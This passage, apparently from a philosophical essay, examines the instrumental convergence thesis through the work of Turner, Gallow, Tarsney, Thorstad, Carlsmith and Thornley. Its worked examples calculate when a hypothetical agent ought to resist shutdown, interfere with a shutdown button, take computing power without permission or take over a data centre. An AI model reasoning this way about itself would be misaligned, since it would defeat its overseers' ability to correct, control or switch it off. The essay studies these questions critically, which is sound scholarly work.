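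The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might turn out to have:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the optimal policy starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

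For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so the formula gives a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state. An agent at a junction can go to any of three states and stay there, so it can pick the best one. The largest of three random numbers averages 0.75, so that is the junction's power. This definition does not refer to control over anyone else.

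There are infinitely many reward functions, so saying what holds for "most" of them requires a way to count. The method takes any reward function, swaps the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the rearrangements favour each option. Suppose that an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and that it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If the rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states, and the shutdown state gets the 10 in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does better to avoid shutdown.

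The theorem about keeping options open generalises this. Suppose one act leads into a large region of states and another into a small one, and the agent can't reach either region by any other act. Suppose also that the large region contains a copy of the small one, meaning that, after relabelling some states, the agent could do everything in the large region that it could do in the small one. Then, for every value of γ and whatever probabilities we first gave the reward functions, at least as many rearrangements make it optimal to enter the large region as to enter the small one. A companion theorem gives the same result for power. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so any region in which the agent can stay put contains a copy of it.

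These results are about verdicts, but they count goals and don't measure how much better one option is than another. If the four rewards were 10, 9.99, 9.98 and 9.97 instead, avoiding shutdown would still be optimal in 18 of the 24 rearrangements. But suppose an agent that tries to avoid shutdown has a 1% risk of being destroyed, with a reward of 0. With the original rewards, the 18 agents that preferred to avoid shutdown expect 9.9 if they take the risk and at most 6 if they don't, so the count stays at 18. With the new rewards, avoiding shutdown is worth at most 9.9 and shutting down is worth at least 9.97, so all 24 agents ought to shut down. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the three-quarters majority would survive a small risk.

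Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that hardly discount the future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but their theorems concern options, and shutdown through its effect on options. Tarsney adds that theorems of this kind assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, and make substantial assumptions about its situation, whereas Bostrom's thesis was meant to cover a wide range of goals and situations.

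### Desires drawn at random

Gallow starts from the same ignorance about goals but represents it differently. He assigns each way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy Sia, then treats her desires as a random draw that meets three conditions. First, the expected number is the same for every world. Second, each world's number is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, learning the numbers for some worlds gives us no information about the numbers for the others.

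He calls an act convergent, in a minimal sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be by picking at random. With four acts to choose from, the probability only has to exceed 25%, a much weaker requirement than the 90% standard. He assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to assign them to decisions. Some of his results hold in every decision of a certain kind, while others depend on the case.

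The verdict depends on what Sia can have desires about. Suppose that for each possible outcome some act is certain to produce it, and that one further act has an uncertain outcome. If Sia cares only about outcomes, no desires could make the uncertain act better than all the others, because she can produce the outcome she likes best. If she can also care about how an outcome comes about, she might prefer not to know what is coming. Gallow calls the first kind of decision small-world and the second grand-world, and thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions. A Sia who wants to calculate digits of pi may dislike interrupting her calculations to turn human beings into computers, and we shouldn't rule that out by assumption.

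He proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, randomly drawn desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. This is because any set of desires can be reversed, so that Sia dislikes each world as much as she liked it before, measured from the common expectation. The reversed desires are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse her preference between the two acts.

This is consistent with the report example, in which computing power helped an agent that wanted its report delivered. On these assumptions, an agent that wants the report never to arrive is equally probable. If computing power only makes delivery more likely, half of such agents would rather do without it. It helps both kinds only if they can decide later how to use it. Any convergence on resources must therefore come from the choices that resources later make possible.

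With three or more acts on offer, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, even in a one-off choice. An act with a certain outcome is worth whatever that one world is worth to her, which may be a lot or very little. An act that might lead to many different worlds is worth an average of them, which tends to fall near the middle, so it is seldom the best choice. If her desires follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Sia is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even chance of two. The effect can be modest. In his illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

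He also proves that in a one-off grand-world choice among *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts the minimum is 25%, so no act can have a probability above 50%. With four acts the minimum is 12.5% and the maximum is 62.5%. With so few acts, no single one could come near the 90% standard, but a class containing most of the available strategies could, and this happens when Sia makes a series of choices.

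Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes she has ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she ought to wait on the first day. This bias towards waiting exists whether Sia is *resolute*, picking the best plan at the start and sticking to it, or *sophisticated*, working out what she would choose later and taking that as given.

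A similar calculation favours keeping one's desires. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that will lead her to choose A. She is therefore comparing three worlds, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If each world is equally likely to be the one she likes best, the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds.

Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving desires and having more choices later. Of these, only preserving desires is on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she thinks differently.

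A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so a resolute Sia with random desires will probably play. An agent can also be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

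### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of goals than Gallow does. He draws a random agent's utility function from a distribution with three properties. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, the distribution rules out no range of utility functions in advance, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

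He then compares positions two at a time, by the lotteries each makes available. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can mean several things.

| What position A offers, compared with position B | How a random agent chooses between them |
|---|---|
| All of B's lotteries, and others besides | More likely to choose A than B |
| All of B's lotteries, with room to shift probability in any direction | Certain to choose A |
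| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others besides | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, with room to shift probability in any direction | More likely to choose A than B, but not certain |

When A is certain to win, the result supports the verdict reading about as strongly as any result could, because it covers virtually all goals. But real choices hardly ever have this structure.

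Turner uses relabelling, which guarantees little on its own. Suppose that going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2, outcome 2 a probability of 1/3 and outcome 3 a probability of 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first swaps the probabilities of outcomes 1 and 2, and the second gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/6, outcome 2 a probability of 2/3 and outcome 3 a probability of 1/6. Going down offers more lotteries, but the extra one only matters to agents that would have gone down anyway. Every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 ought to go up, and every agent with the opposite preference ought to go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

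Tarsney proves that no scale can both rank every position by power and predict the choices of random agents. In a version of his proof with four outcomes, an agent in the *veto* position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. An agent in the *boost* position can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, so its expected utility is 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, so it gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost.

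Rearranging the outcomes doesn't settle which position is more powerful, because an easy-to-please agent is still easy to please after any rearrangement. We would need to know how common each sort of agent is, and the three assumptions don't determine that. In choices like this, the verdict reading gives no answer until we know something about where the agents' goals come from.

The exception is a choice in which one option leads to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. If it can otherwise expect 0.3, it ought to gamble on absolute power when the risk of the worst outcome is below 70%. If it can otherwise expect 0.9, the risk must be below 10%. Power that is nearly absolute is nearly as attractive. But Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively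 little from convergence in a crowded world where nobody can hope for such power, and where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

Tarsney's framework leaves out preferences about acts themselves, which Gallow allows. An agent might be averse to seeking power and refuse to seek it even when power would bring about the outcomes it wants. Tarsney concedes that no option would then be certain to win. He suggests that the weaker results might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it.

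### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorems begins by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem, going there tends to be optimal. In the example with four end states, replacing shutdown with 97 ways of counting sheep would make Dreamland the best destination in 97% of rearrangements.

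Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then we could remove the danger just by telling our machines about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If one state can become 97 without affecting what the agent does, it can't matter much that shutdown is only one state.

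A defender can explain why Dreamland's 97 states should count as one. Nothing that happens there affects the world outside, so an agent that wants a report delivered or a beach's sand counted gets the same result from all of them. States outside Dreamland differ in what they let the agent bring about. On this reply, counting states makes sense if we count only differences that matter to the agent's goals. The reply assumes that most goals concern the world outside, which is plausible but makes the theorem less general.

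Tarsney's framework gives another answer. In his simplest comparison, one position is more powerful than another only if it offers all the same lotteries, without relabelling, and more. If Dreamland stays open, an agent outside can still go in later, but an agent inside can't come out, so staying outside is the more powerful position however many sheep there are to count in Dreamland. Thorstad's version avoids this result because an agent that enters one of the ordinary rooms can't reach Dreamland afterwards, but a real machine that delays being switched off can usually still switch itself off later.

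### The agent's own goals

Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about a particular agent by rearranging its values. An agent might value being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but given the values it has, it ought to shut down, and it will if it is rational.

Thorstad uses his own case to argue against one possible reading of the count, that this agent is lucky because it could easily have had other values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it isn't just luck that he is not one. If blackmail is added at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 rearrangements favour a crime, the same three quarters as in the shutdown example, but this doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal.

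In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) attributes part of the problem to the theorems' neutrality about designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices human designers make. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. Thorstad grants that choosing the right rewards may be hard, but says this needs a separate argument.

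Defenders of the verdict reading can concede much of this. The Arbital entry on GreaterWrong makes much the same point about an oak tree. If a particular oak is precious to you, you won't cut it down for wood, and it doesn't matter that most other goals you might have had would recommend it. According to the entry, a convergence claim is also not a forecast of what any laboratory will build. "For most goals, the agent ought to seek power" and "this agent ought not to" can both be true. Turner, too, may have come to give psychology more importance, judging by the title of his January 2026 post, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*.

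The dispute is then about how closely the process that gives agents their goals resembles a random draw. Thorstad's example shows that upbringing can make some values much more likely than their rearrangements. It doesn't show that training does the same for machines, though he argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random, but adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

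A defender can also make the case without rearrangements. In Thorstad's examples the agent has an attitude to the act itself, since one agent abhors robbery and another values shutdown at 3. Many goals don't concern shutdown at all. The agent with the report to deliver places no value on running or on being switched off, so which it ought to prefer depends on whether the report would still arrive. If the report is unfinished and nobody else will send it, the agent ought to keep running unless resisting shutdown is too risky. If the report has already arrived, the agent has no reason to keep running.

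## What each reading allows us to predict

An agent that ought, by its own goals, to keep running may still let its operator switch it off, perhaps because it never thought of resisting or because it is bad at acting on its own conclusions. We therefore cannot predict an agent's behaviour from a claim about its reasons alone, and the three readings first differ over how to get from reasons to behaviour.

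### From a reason to an act

To forecast that an agent will go after resources because it has reason to, one needs four claims:

1. The agent has a reason to acquire resources.
2. It recognises this reason, and any reasons against.
3. The reason is decisive, so the agent ought to acquire them.
4. The agent does what its reasons require.

On the pro tanto reading, the thesis gives us only the claim that almost every agent has the reason, and we have to argue for everything else a prediction requires. On the prima facie reading, we don't know even that a particular agent has the reason, though we should presume it does until we learn more. The all-things-considered reading gives us much more, since it includes the claim that the reason is decisive for most goals in the decision at hand. We would still have to show that the agent recognises what it ought to do and does it.

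The number of machines that pursue a resource can be much smaller than the number that have a reason to. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 machines with various goals have a reason to acquire more energy. If 80% of those recognise the reason, and it is decisive for half of the remaining 720, that leaves 360. If 95% of these act accordingly, 342 machines pursue energy, about a third of the original 1,000.

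An agent can also act because it is mistaken. Ruth set out to see her friend because she wrongly thought she had promised to, and a machine that wrongly believes it needs more energy will look for some even though it has no reason to. A machine that overlooks a serious risk will act on a reason that the risk outweighs. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know what it believes as well as what reasons it has.

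### Bostrom's "implying"

Bostrom uses the word "implying" to move from the claim that certain things are useful to the claim that agents will pursue them. If he means logical implication, a single case with a true premise and a false conclusion refutes it. The agent with a report to deliver provides one. Extra computing power would raise its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.97, but when 20% of attempts to get the power fail, it ought to start work without it. In a world of such agents, each with something different to deliver, the power would be useful to all of them, but none that was rational and well informed would try to get it.

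He may only mean that usefulness makes pursuit more likely. This seems right, because agents go after useful things more often than useless ones. But it would be true even if the probability of pursuit rose only from 1% to 2%. The size of the increase depends on how often useful things are worth the trouble of getting, and the premise leaves that open.

The conclusion also varies in strength. Bostrom's official formulation is about "many intelligent agents", but just before it he writes that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of these goals. The 2014 version, which Gallow quotes, has "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". If 342 machines in 1,000 look for energy, then many do, but nowhere near almost all. The claim about "many" agents is easier to defend but much less useful to someone worried about one particular machine.

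Gallow's remark about becoming a billionaire shows where the gap in the inference is. He has a reason to want a billion dollars and acknowledges it, and he seems to be acting on his own conclusions. But the reason is outweighed, so making him cleverer or more resolute would not by itself change his mind.

The word "incentivised" hides this gap, because it can mean either that success would be valuable to an agent or that it would be rational for the agent to try. Gallow calls the slide between the two a motte-and-bailey, which means defending the easier claim when challenged and then returning to the harder one. In the first, easier sense, Gallow himself is incentivised to become a billionaire, even if it would not be rational for him to try.

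Joseph Carlsmith gives a related example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), replying to the objection that humans are intelligent but don't seem especially hungry for power. Most people would be unwise to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Carlsmith's answer is that people have a reason to seek power all along, and act on it when power is easy to get.

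Carlsmith is also more explicit than Bostrom about what a forecast requires. He suggests that we should expect a system to seek power by default if, in the circumstances, it would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives, seeking power would promote those objectives, and its understanding of the world lets it recognise this. These conditions ensure that the system has a reason to seek power and can recognise it. Whether they also ensure that this reason is decisive depends on what "promote" means. Trying to get computing power can promote delivery of the report compared with doing nothing but not compared with starting work, and a planner would consider both alternatives. So the forecast follows only if seeking power would serve the objectives better than anything else the system could do.

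Carlsmith says he tried to build something like the validity of these forecasts into his definitions of planning and awareness. He also says this part of his argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, because one can use a weak notion of planning at one point and a strong one at another. That worry seems well placed, since a system can plan in the weak sense of working out steps towards a target without comparing all of its options.

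### What intelligence adds

Bostrom's best argument for the inference is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its "true instrumental reasons" and act on them. He concludes that convergent reasons become more useful for prediction as agents become more intelligent. Greater intelligence does narrow the gap. If all 1,000 machines recognised their reasons and acted on them, 450 would go after energy instead of 342.

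The other 450 machines with a reason to get energy would not pursue it, and greater insight would only make it clearer to them that they shouldn't. Recognising a reason means seeing that it exists and how much it weighs, but this doesn't add to its weight. A person who fully appreciates how pleasant a second glass of wine would be, and also how early the train leaves, has no more reason to drink the wine than someone who has given it no thought.

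Greater intelligence can even turn an agent away from resources, because the true instrumental reasons it discovers can include reasons against acquiring them. Suppose the agent with the report hasn't noticed that 20% of attempts to get computing power fail. It compares 0.97 with the extra power to 0.90 without it, and tries to get the power. A more intelligent agent would discover the risk and start work without it.

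Greater intelligence might also change what the agent ought to do, in either direction. If it made the agent better at getting computing power, so that only 5% of attempts failed, the agent ought to try. But if it also made the agent so good at writing reports that it had a 0.96 chance of success without extra power, the agent ought to start work without trying for more, even at that lower failure rate, because trying would reduce its chance to 0.9415. (This assumes that the extra power would still give it a 0.97 chance, and that a failed attempt would still leave it with 0.40.) Since greater intelligence can reduce an agent's need for resources as well as make it better at getting them, one has to know which effect is larger before concluding that a superintelligent agent would seek more.

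A capable agent might also never consider seeking power. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and plans, against its designers' wishes, to send electricity to only one of two towns. The system might understand the world well enough to see that hacking into more computers would help, yet never consider doing so. Training could produce systems like this, since trainers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe.

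Carlsmith doubts that such a blind spot would be easy to maintain, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was well placed to notice. Ben Garfinkel suggested a human parallel to him, that people rarely consider plans involving murder. Carlsmith replies that murder would hardly ever serve most people's aims anyway, so they lose little by ignoring it. When murder would consistently serve someone's aims, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless place, he expects that person to consider it much more often. If he is right, we should trust a blind spot least in the cases where it matters, when seeking power would be the agent's best option.

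Usefulness can also lead to behaviour without anyone recognising a reason for it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team a reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects. The hiders, for example, learned to lock a ramp inside their room before the seekers could use it to get in.

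Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning we should attribute to these agents. They may not have planned at all, and training may just have reinforced whatever moves led to reward. The usefulness of the ramp would then explain the behaviour, as the zombie attack explained the empty town, even though no agent recognised that usefulness or acted in light of it. But whether usefulness leads to behaviour in this way depends on the training, and Carlsmith notes that the case for expecting power-seeking in new circumstances is weaker if the training also selected against it.

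### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things besides money. He admits to bending his scruples now and then, but he would not "toss them dramatically aside" even for a great deal of money.

Thorstad uses the example to distinguish claims about usefulness, which concern goals, from forecasts, which concern agents who usually have more than one goal. If he wanted only a larger house, robbing the bank might be his best plan, and the same might be true if he wanted only a yacht or only early retirement. This doesn't show that robbery is the best plan for someone who wants all three and also wants to treat people fairly. A claim that holds for most goals taken singly may therefore be false of most agents.

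Even an agent that pursues power may stop well before it becomes dangerous. Thorstad therefore distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue certain things from a third, stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. For example, he pursues money, in that he hopes to be paid every month, but far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over everyone else. He thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people don't find world domination appealing.

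The gap exists even for an agent with no scruples. Suppose that the agent with the report can try for a modest amount of extra computing power, which would give it a 0.97 chance of success, or try to take over an entire data centre, which would give it 0.99. If 5% of the modest attempts fail and 10% of the takeovers do, and failure leaves a 0.40 chance either way, the overall chance of success is 0.9415 for the modest attempt and 0.931 for the takeover. The agent ought to seek more power, but not as much as it could get. If only 5% of takeovers failed, the takeover would give it a 0.9605 chance, and it ought to attempt that instead.

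Many people try to close the gap by arguing that AI systems will probably be misaligned, meaning roughly that they will have goals that their designers did not intend or that are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. The argument therefore requires a further claim, that the way people build and train these systems will give them goals that are badly wrong in a particular way.

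### Agents that may not maximise

The forecasts so far assume that an agent that recognises its best option will choose it. Thorstad notes that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit treat artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them, often by maximising expected utility. He says this may not be obvious, citing Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025).

The usual argument for the assumption is that agents which don't maximise expected utility are open to sure losses. For example, an agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and be willing to pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. Starting with tea, it swaps for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and has lost three pennies. Since training penalises such losses, the argument goes, a highly trained agent will no longer have preferences that expose it to them.

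Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his theorems but is sceptical of this defence of it, and refers readers to Bales. One weakness of the defence is that training can penalise only losses that occur during training. An agent that never meets anyone offering these swaps loses nothing from its odd preferences, much as Bostrom's agent that expects no clever bookmaker has little to lose from incoherent beliefs.

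The doubt matters most for forecasts that depend on fine comparisons. An agent that wants only a good enough chance of delivering its report may have no decisive reason either to start work or to try for more power, so we can't predict which it will do from its goal and its risks. The doubt matters less for cruder forecasts. People are not strict expected-utility maximisers, but most of them would still cross the street for the cheque. A forecast of that kind requires an agent that usually takes a large and obvious gain when it gives up almost nothing to get it.

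### What each reading licenses

The table assumes an agent that recognises its reasons and generally acts on them.

| Reading | What we start from | What we must add to forecast an act | What we may conclude without adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro tanto | Almost every agent has a real reason to acquire resources | That nothing outweighs the reason | An explanation of the act after the event; a forecast for cases in which nothing counts against it; a forecast that it becomes more common as its costs fall |
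| Presumption | An unfamiliar agent probably has such a reason | That this agent does have it, and that nothing outweighs it | A starting estimate, to revise once we know the agent's goal |
| Verdict | For most goals, an agent with that goal ought to acquire resources in a given decision | That this agent's goals support the same verdict | A forecast for a rational agent with one of those goals, in that decision |

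A pro tanto reason is most easily used to explain an act after the event. If an agent acquires computing power, we can cite the better chance of success it offered. If the agent doesn't, we can cite the same benefit and add that the risk outweighed it. Because the reason fits either outcome, being able to cite it afterwards is weak evidence that we could have predicted the act. The agent may also have had the reason without acting on it, as when the corrupt finance minister had an excellent reason to tax sugary drinks but taxed them for a different one.

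A pro tanto reason lets us predict that an agent will act on it when nothing counts against doing so and no alternative is better. If a failed attempt to get computing power did no harm and took no time, the agent with the report would do better by trying first, so we should expect it to try. But what counts against an act depends on the agent's own goals, so an observer who sees no drawback may have missed something the agent cares about.

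It also lets us predict that more agents ought to pursue a resource as the risk or effort of getting it falls. Agents with different goals will accept different levels of risk and effort for the same resource, so a reduction in either brings it within the limits of more of them. We can predict this without knowing any single agent's limit. Bostrom reasons this way about space. He argues that an agent able to build self-copying probes could spread through much of the universe by launching one that works, so even a small benefit would make the launch worthwhile.

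The forecast holds only if the alternatives stay the same. Suppose that only 5% of attempts to take computing power without asking fail, down from 20%, but the operator also becomes more generous and grants nine requests in ten. Asking then gives the agent a 0.963 chance of delivering its report and taking gives it 0.9415, so it ought to ask even though taking has become safer.

Good behaviour in the past is weak evidence that an agent has no reason to do harm. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi and cooperates with people because that is currently the best way to get more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed. Anyone who had treated its long record of cooperation as proof that it had no reason to do harm would have missed that the reason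 was there but outweighed.

A presumption gives us a starting probability. Suppose 90 of every 100 machines have some use for more energy, so we start out 90% confident that an unfamiliar machine does. We then learn that its makers trained it to run short errands. If 9 of the 90 machines that have a use for more energy were trained this way, and 9 of the 10 that don't, our confidence should fall to 50%. Once we know the machine's exact goals, we can drop the estimate and work out whether more energy would help achieve them.

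How far we should revise the estimate depends on how much we trust what we have learned. Tarsney describes an argument of this kind. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, and if it is hard to be sure before release that training has given an agent the goals we wanted, then we should not be extremely confident that the agent won't seek power. Because this conclusion is about our confidence, it could be true even if no actual agent will seek power. Tarsney is unsure how strong the wider argument is, because it isn't yet clear that giving agents the right goals will be hard.

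An all-things-considered verdict supports the most definite prediction, but only about the decision it covers. Thorstad criticises Turner and his colleagues for moving from theorems about keeping options open to a conjecture about gathering resources. An agent can keep its options open without gathering resources at everyone else's expense. Gallow points out that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on it. Thorstad adds that power, as the theorems define it, means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that for a goal such as saving the whales.

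The forecast is also more reliable when the agent's reasons clearly favour one option. If 12% of attempts to get computing power fail, the agent with the report ought to try, since its chance of success is then slightly above 0.90. If it misjudges the failure rate as 13%, it will start work instead. The agent with a theorem to prove ought to try as long as fewer than about 82% of attempts fail, so it could overestimate the risk sixfold and still try.

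## How much the convergent reasons weigh and what could outweigh them

If the reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown is strong, few other considerations will outweigh it and we can often predict that agents will act on it, but if it is weak, almost any other consideration might outweigh it. The literature has mostly left open how strong these reasons are. Sharadin suspects that they are very weak, and says in a footnote that he argues for this in a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024). He describes his finding there as that the reasons are "potentially maximally weak", which presumably means that any opposing reason could outweigh them.

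### Why the reasons might be weak

With some goals, an agent has little to gain from acquiring more resources. The agent with the report to deliver has a 0.90 chance of success if it starts work now. Certain delivery would be worth 1, so more resources could add at most 0.10. If the agent also counts acting against its operator's wishes as a loss of more than 0.10 on the same scale, no amount of computing power would make doing so worthwhile. The limit shrinks as the agent gets better at its job, falling to 0.01 once its chance of success without extra resources is 0.99.

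Sharadin suggests in another footnote that there may be infinitely many goals that moderate levels of resources serve as well as extreme levels. For those goals, the reason to go from moderate to extreme levels has little or no weight. He also expects that even an agent with a reason to acquire extreme levels would have strong reasons to acquire moderate levels, and he leaves open which reasons would be stronger.

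Agents with several goals weigh them against each other, as Thorstad does when he chooses not to rob a bank. He therefore argues that anyone forecasting a catastrophe must show that artificial agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, would greatly hinder many final goals. For example, an agent that wants to teach children to read can't do so if there are no children. So in the situations that people worry about most, agents with a wide range of goals have a reason to hold back, and perhaps to let people switch them off. We could remove this difficulty by assuming that agents place no final value on human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. But Thorstad calls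 these strong premises, and they don't follow from the claim that survival is useful.

These are good arguments about agents whose goals can be fully achieved or depend on people, but they don't apply to an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

### Why they might be heavy

Suppose that an agent values each new digit of pi at 1. There is always another digit to compute, so it can always do better. If one data centre gives it a million digits, a second gives it a million more, and that gain is worth as much as the first. Whatever fixed disadvantage comes with acquiring more computing power, a large enough amount will outweigh it. This depends on later digits being worth as much as the first. If each digit were worth half as much as the one before, all the digits together would be worth less than twice the first, and a large enough fixed disadvantage would outweigh any amount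 of computing power.

A weak reason can also be decisive if no reason opposes it. Gallow quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. The atoms in one person's body would be worth very little to an agent with a planet to draw on, but the agent in the aphorism would use them anyway because it gives the person's life no weight.

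Elliott Thornley makes a similar point about shutdown with a theorem described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly in several familiar ways and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. He proves that an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably interfere.

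On Thornley's assumptions, the agent will interfere with the button even if its preference is very slight. Suppose the agent has a 0.90 chance of delivering the report if it keeps running, and a colleague who took over would have a 0.89 chance. The probability that the button is pressed is 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if it interferes. Interfering then raises the chance of delivery by 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004, which is enough for the agent to do it. If the colleague's chance were only 0.30, interfering would add 0.4 × 0.60, or 0.24.

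If the agent instead minds interfering by 0.05, it will leave the button alone when the colleague is the more capable one, because interfering would gain it only 0.004. It will still interfere when the colleague is the less capable one. The assumption of indifference matters because it removes any reason against interfering that could outweigh the reason to interfere.

People who expect the reasons to be decisive also argue that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with much smaller drawbacks than we can. Gallow replies that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. This reply is strongest when the drawback is what the act does to other people, because greater ability doesn't reduce that. A perfect bank robber would run no risk, but the bank's customers would lose just as much, and a robber who cared about them would have the same reason not to rob the bank. So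 an agent's greater ability supports the view that the reasons are decisive only if the agent has no objection to the act itself. Gallow's reply also applies to people who say the drawbacks would be large, since they too are guessing at the agent's desires.

The convergent reasons are overwhelming for an agent that has an open-ended goal, cares about nothing else and can easily get what it wants. Each condition narrows the range of agents, but the thesis was supposed to hold for almost all of them. Tarsney's case of near-absolute power, which attracts agents with almost any goal but is rarely available, comes closest to an exception.

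### What could stand on the other side

An agent's other final goals are the most obvious source of opposing reasons, and one of those goals could apply only when somebody makes a request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he tells it to. He explains this by distinguishing unconditional from conditional preferences. The dog prefers to eat the thing, but prefers to drop it if told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if its operator asks. It would still have a reason to continue its task, but the request would outweigh that reason.

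Other opposing reasons are instrumental. Sharadin observes that philosophers before Bostrom who argued for convergent reasons, including Kant and Rawls, usually reached optimistic conclusions. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argued that all rational agents have an instrumental reason to value their own capacity for having goals, and that a commitment to morality is part of being an agent. If any of these arguments works for machines, then machines have a convergent reason to cooperate that weighs against their convergent reason to take resources.

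Its weight, however, probably depends on how much the agent needs other people. Kant's argument for helping others, for instance, was about agents with limited powers. In the earlier example of the operator who grants half of all requests, asking for computing power is better than taking it without permission if more than about 6% of attempts to take it fail. An agent skilful enough to fail less often would serve its one goal better by taking it. That skill also makes the operator's help less valuable. Bostrom allows that we might arrange matters so that an agent serves its own ends best by promoting human welfare, but he uses the example of the agent calculating pi to warn against relying on this.

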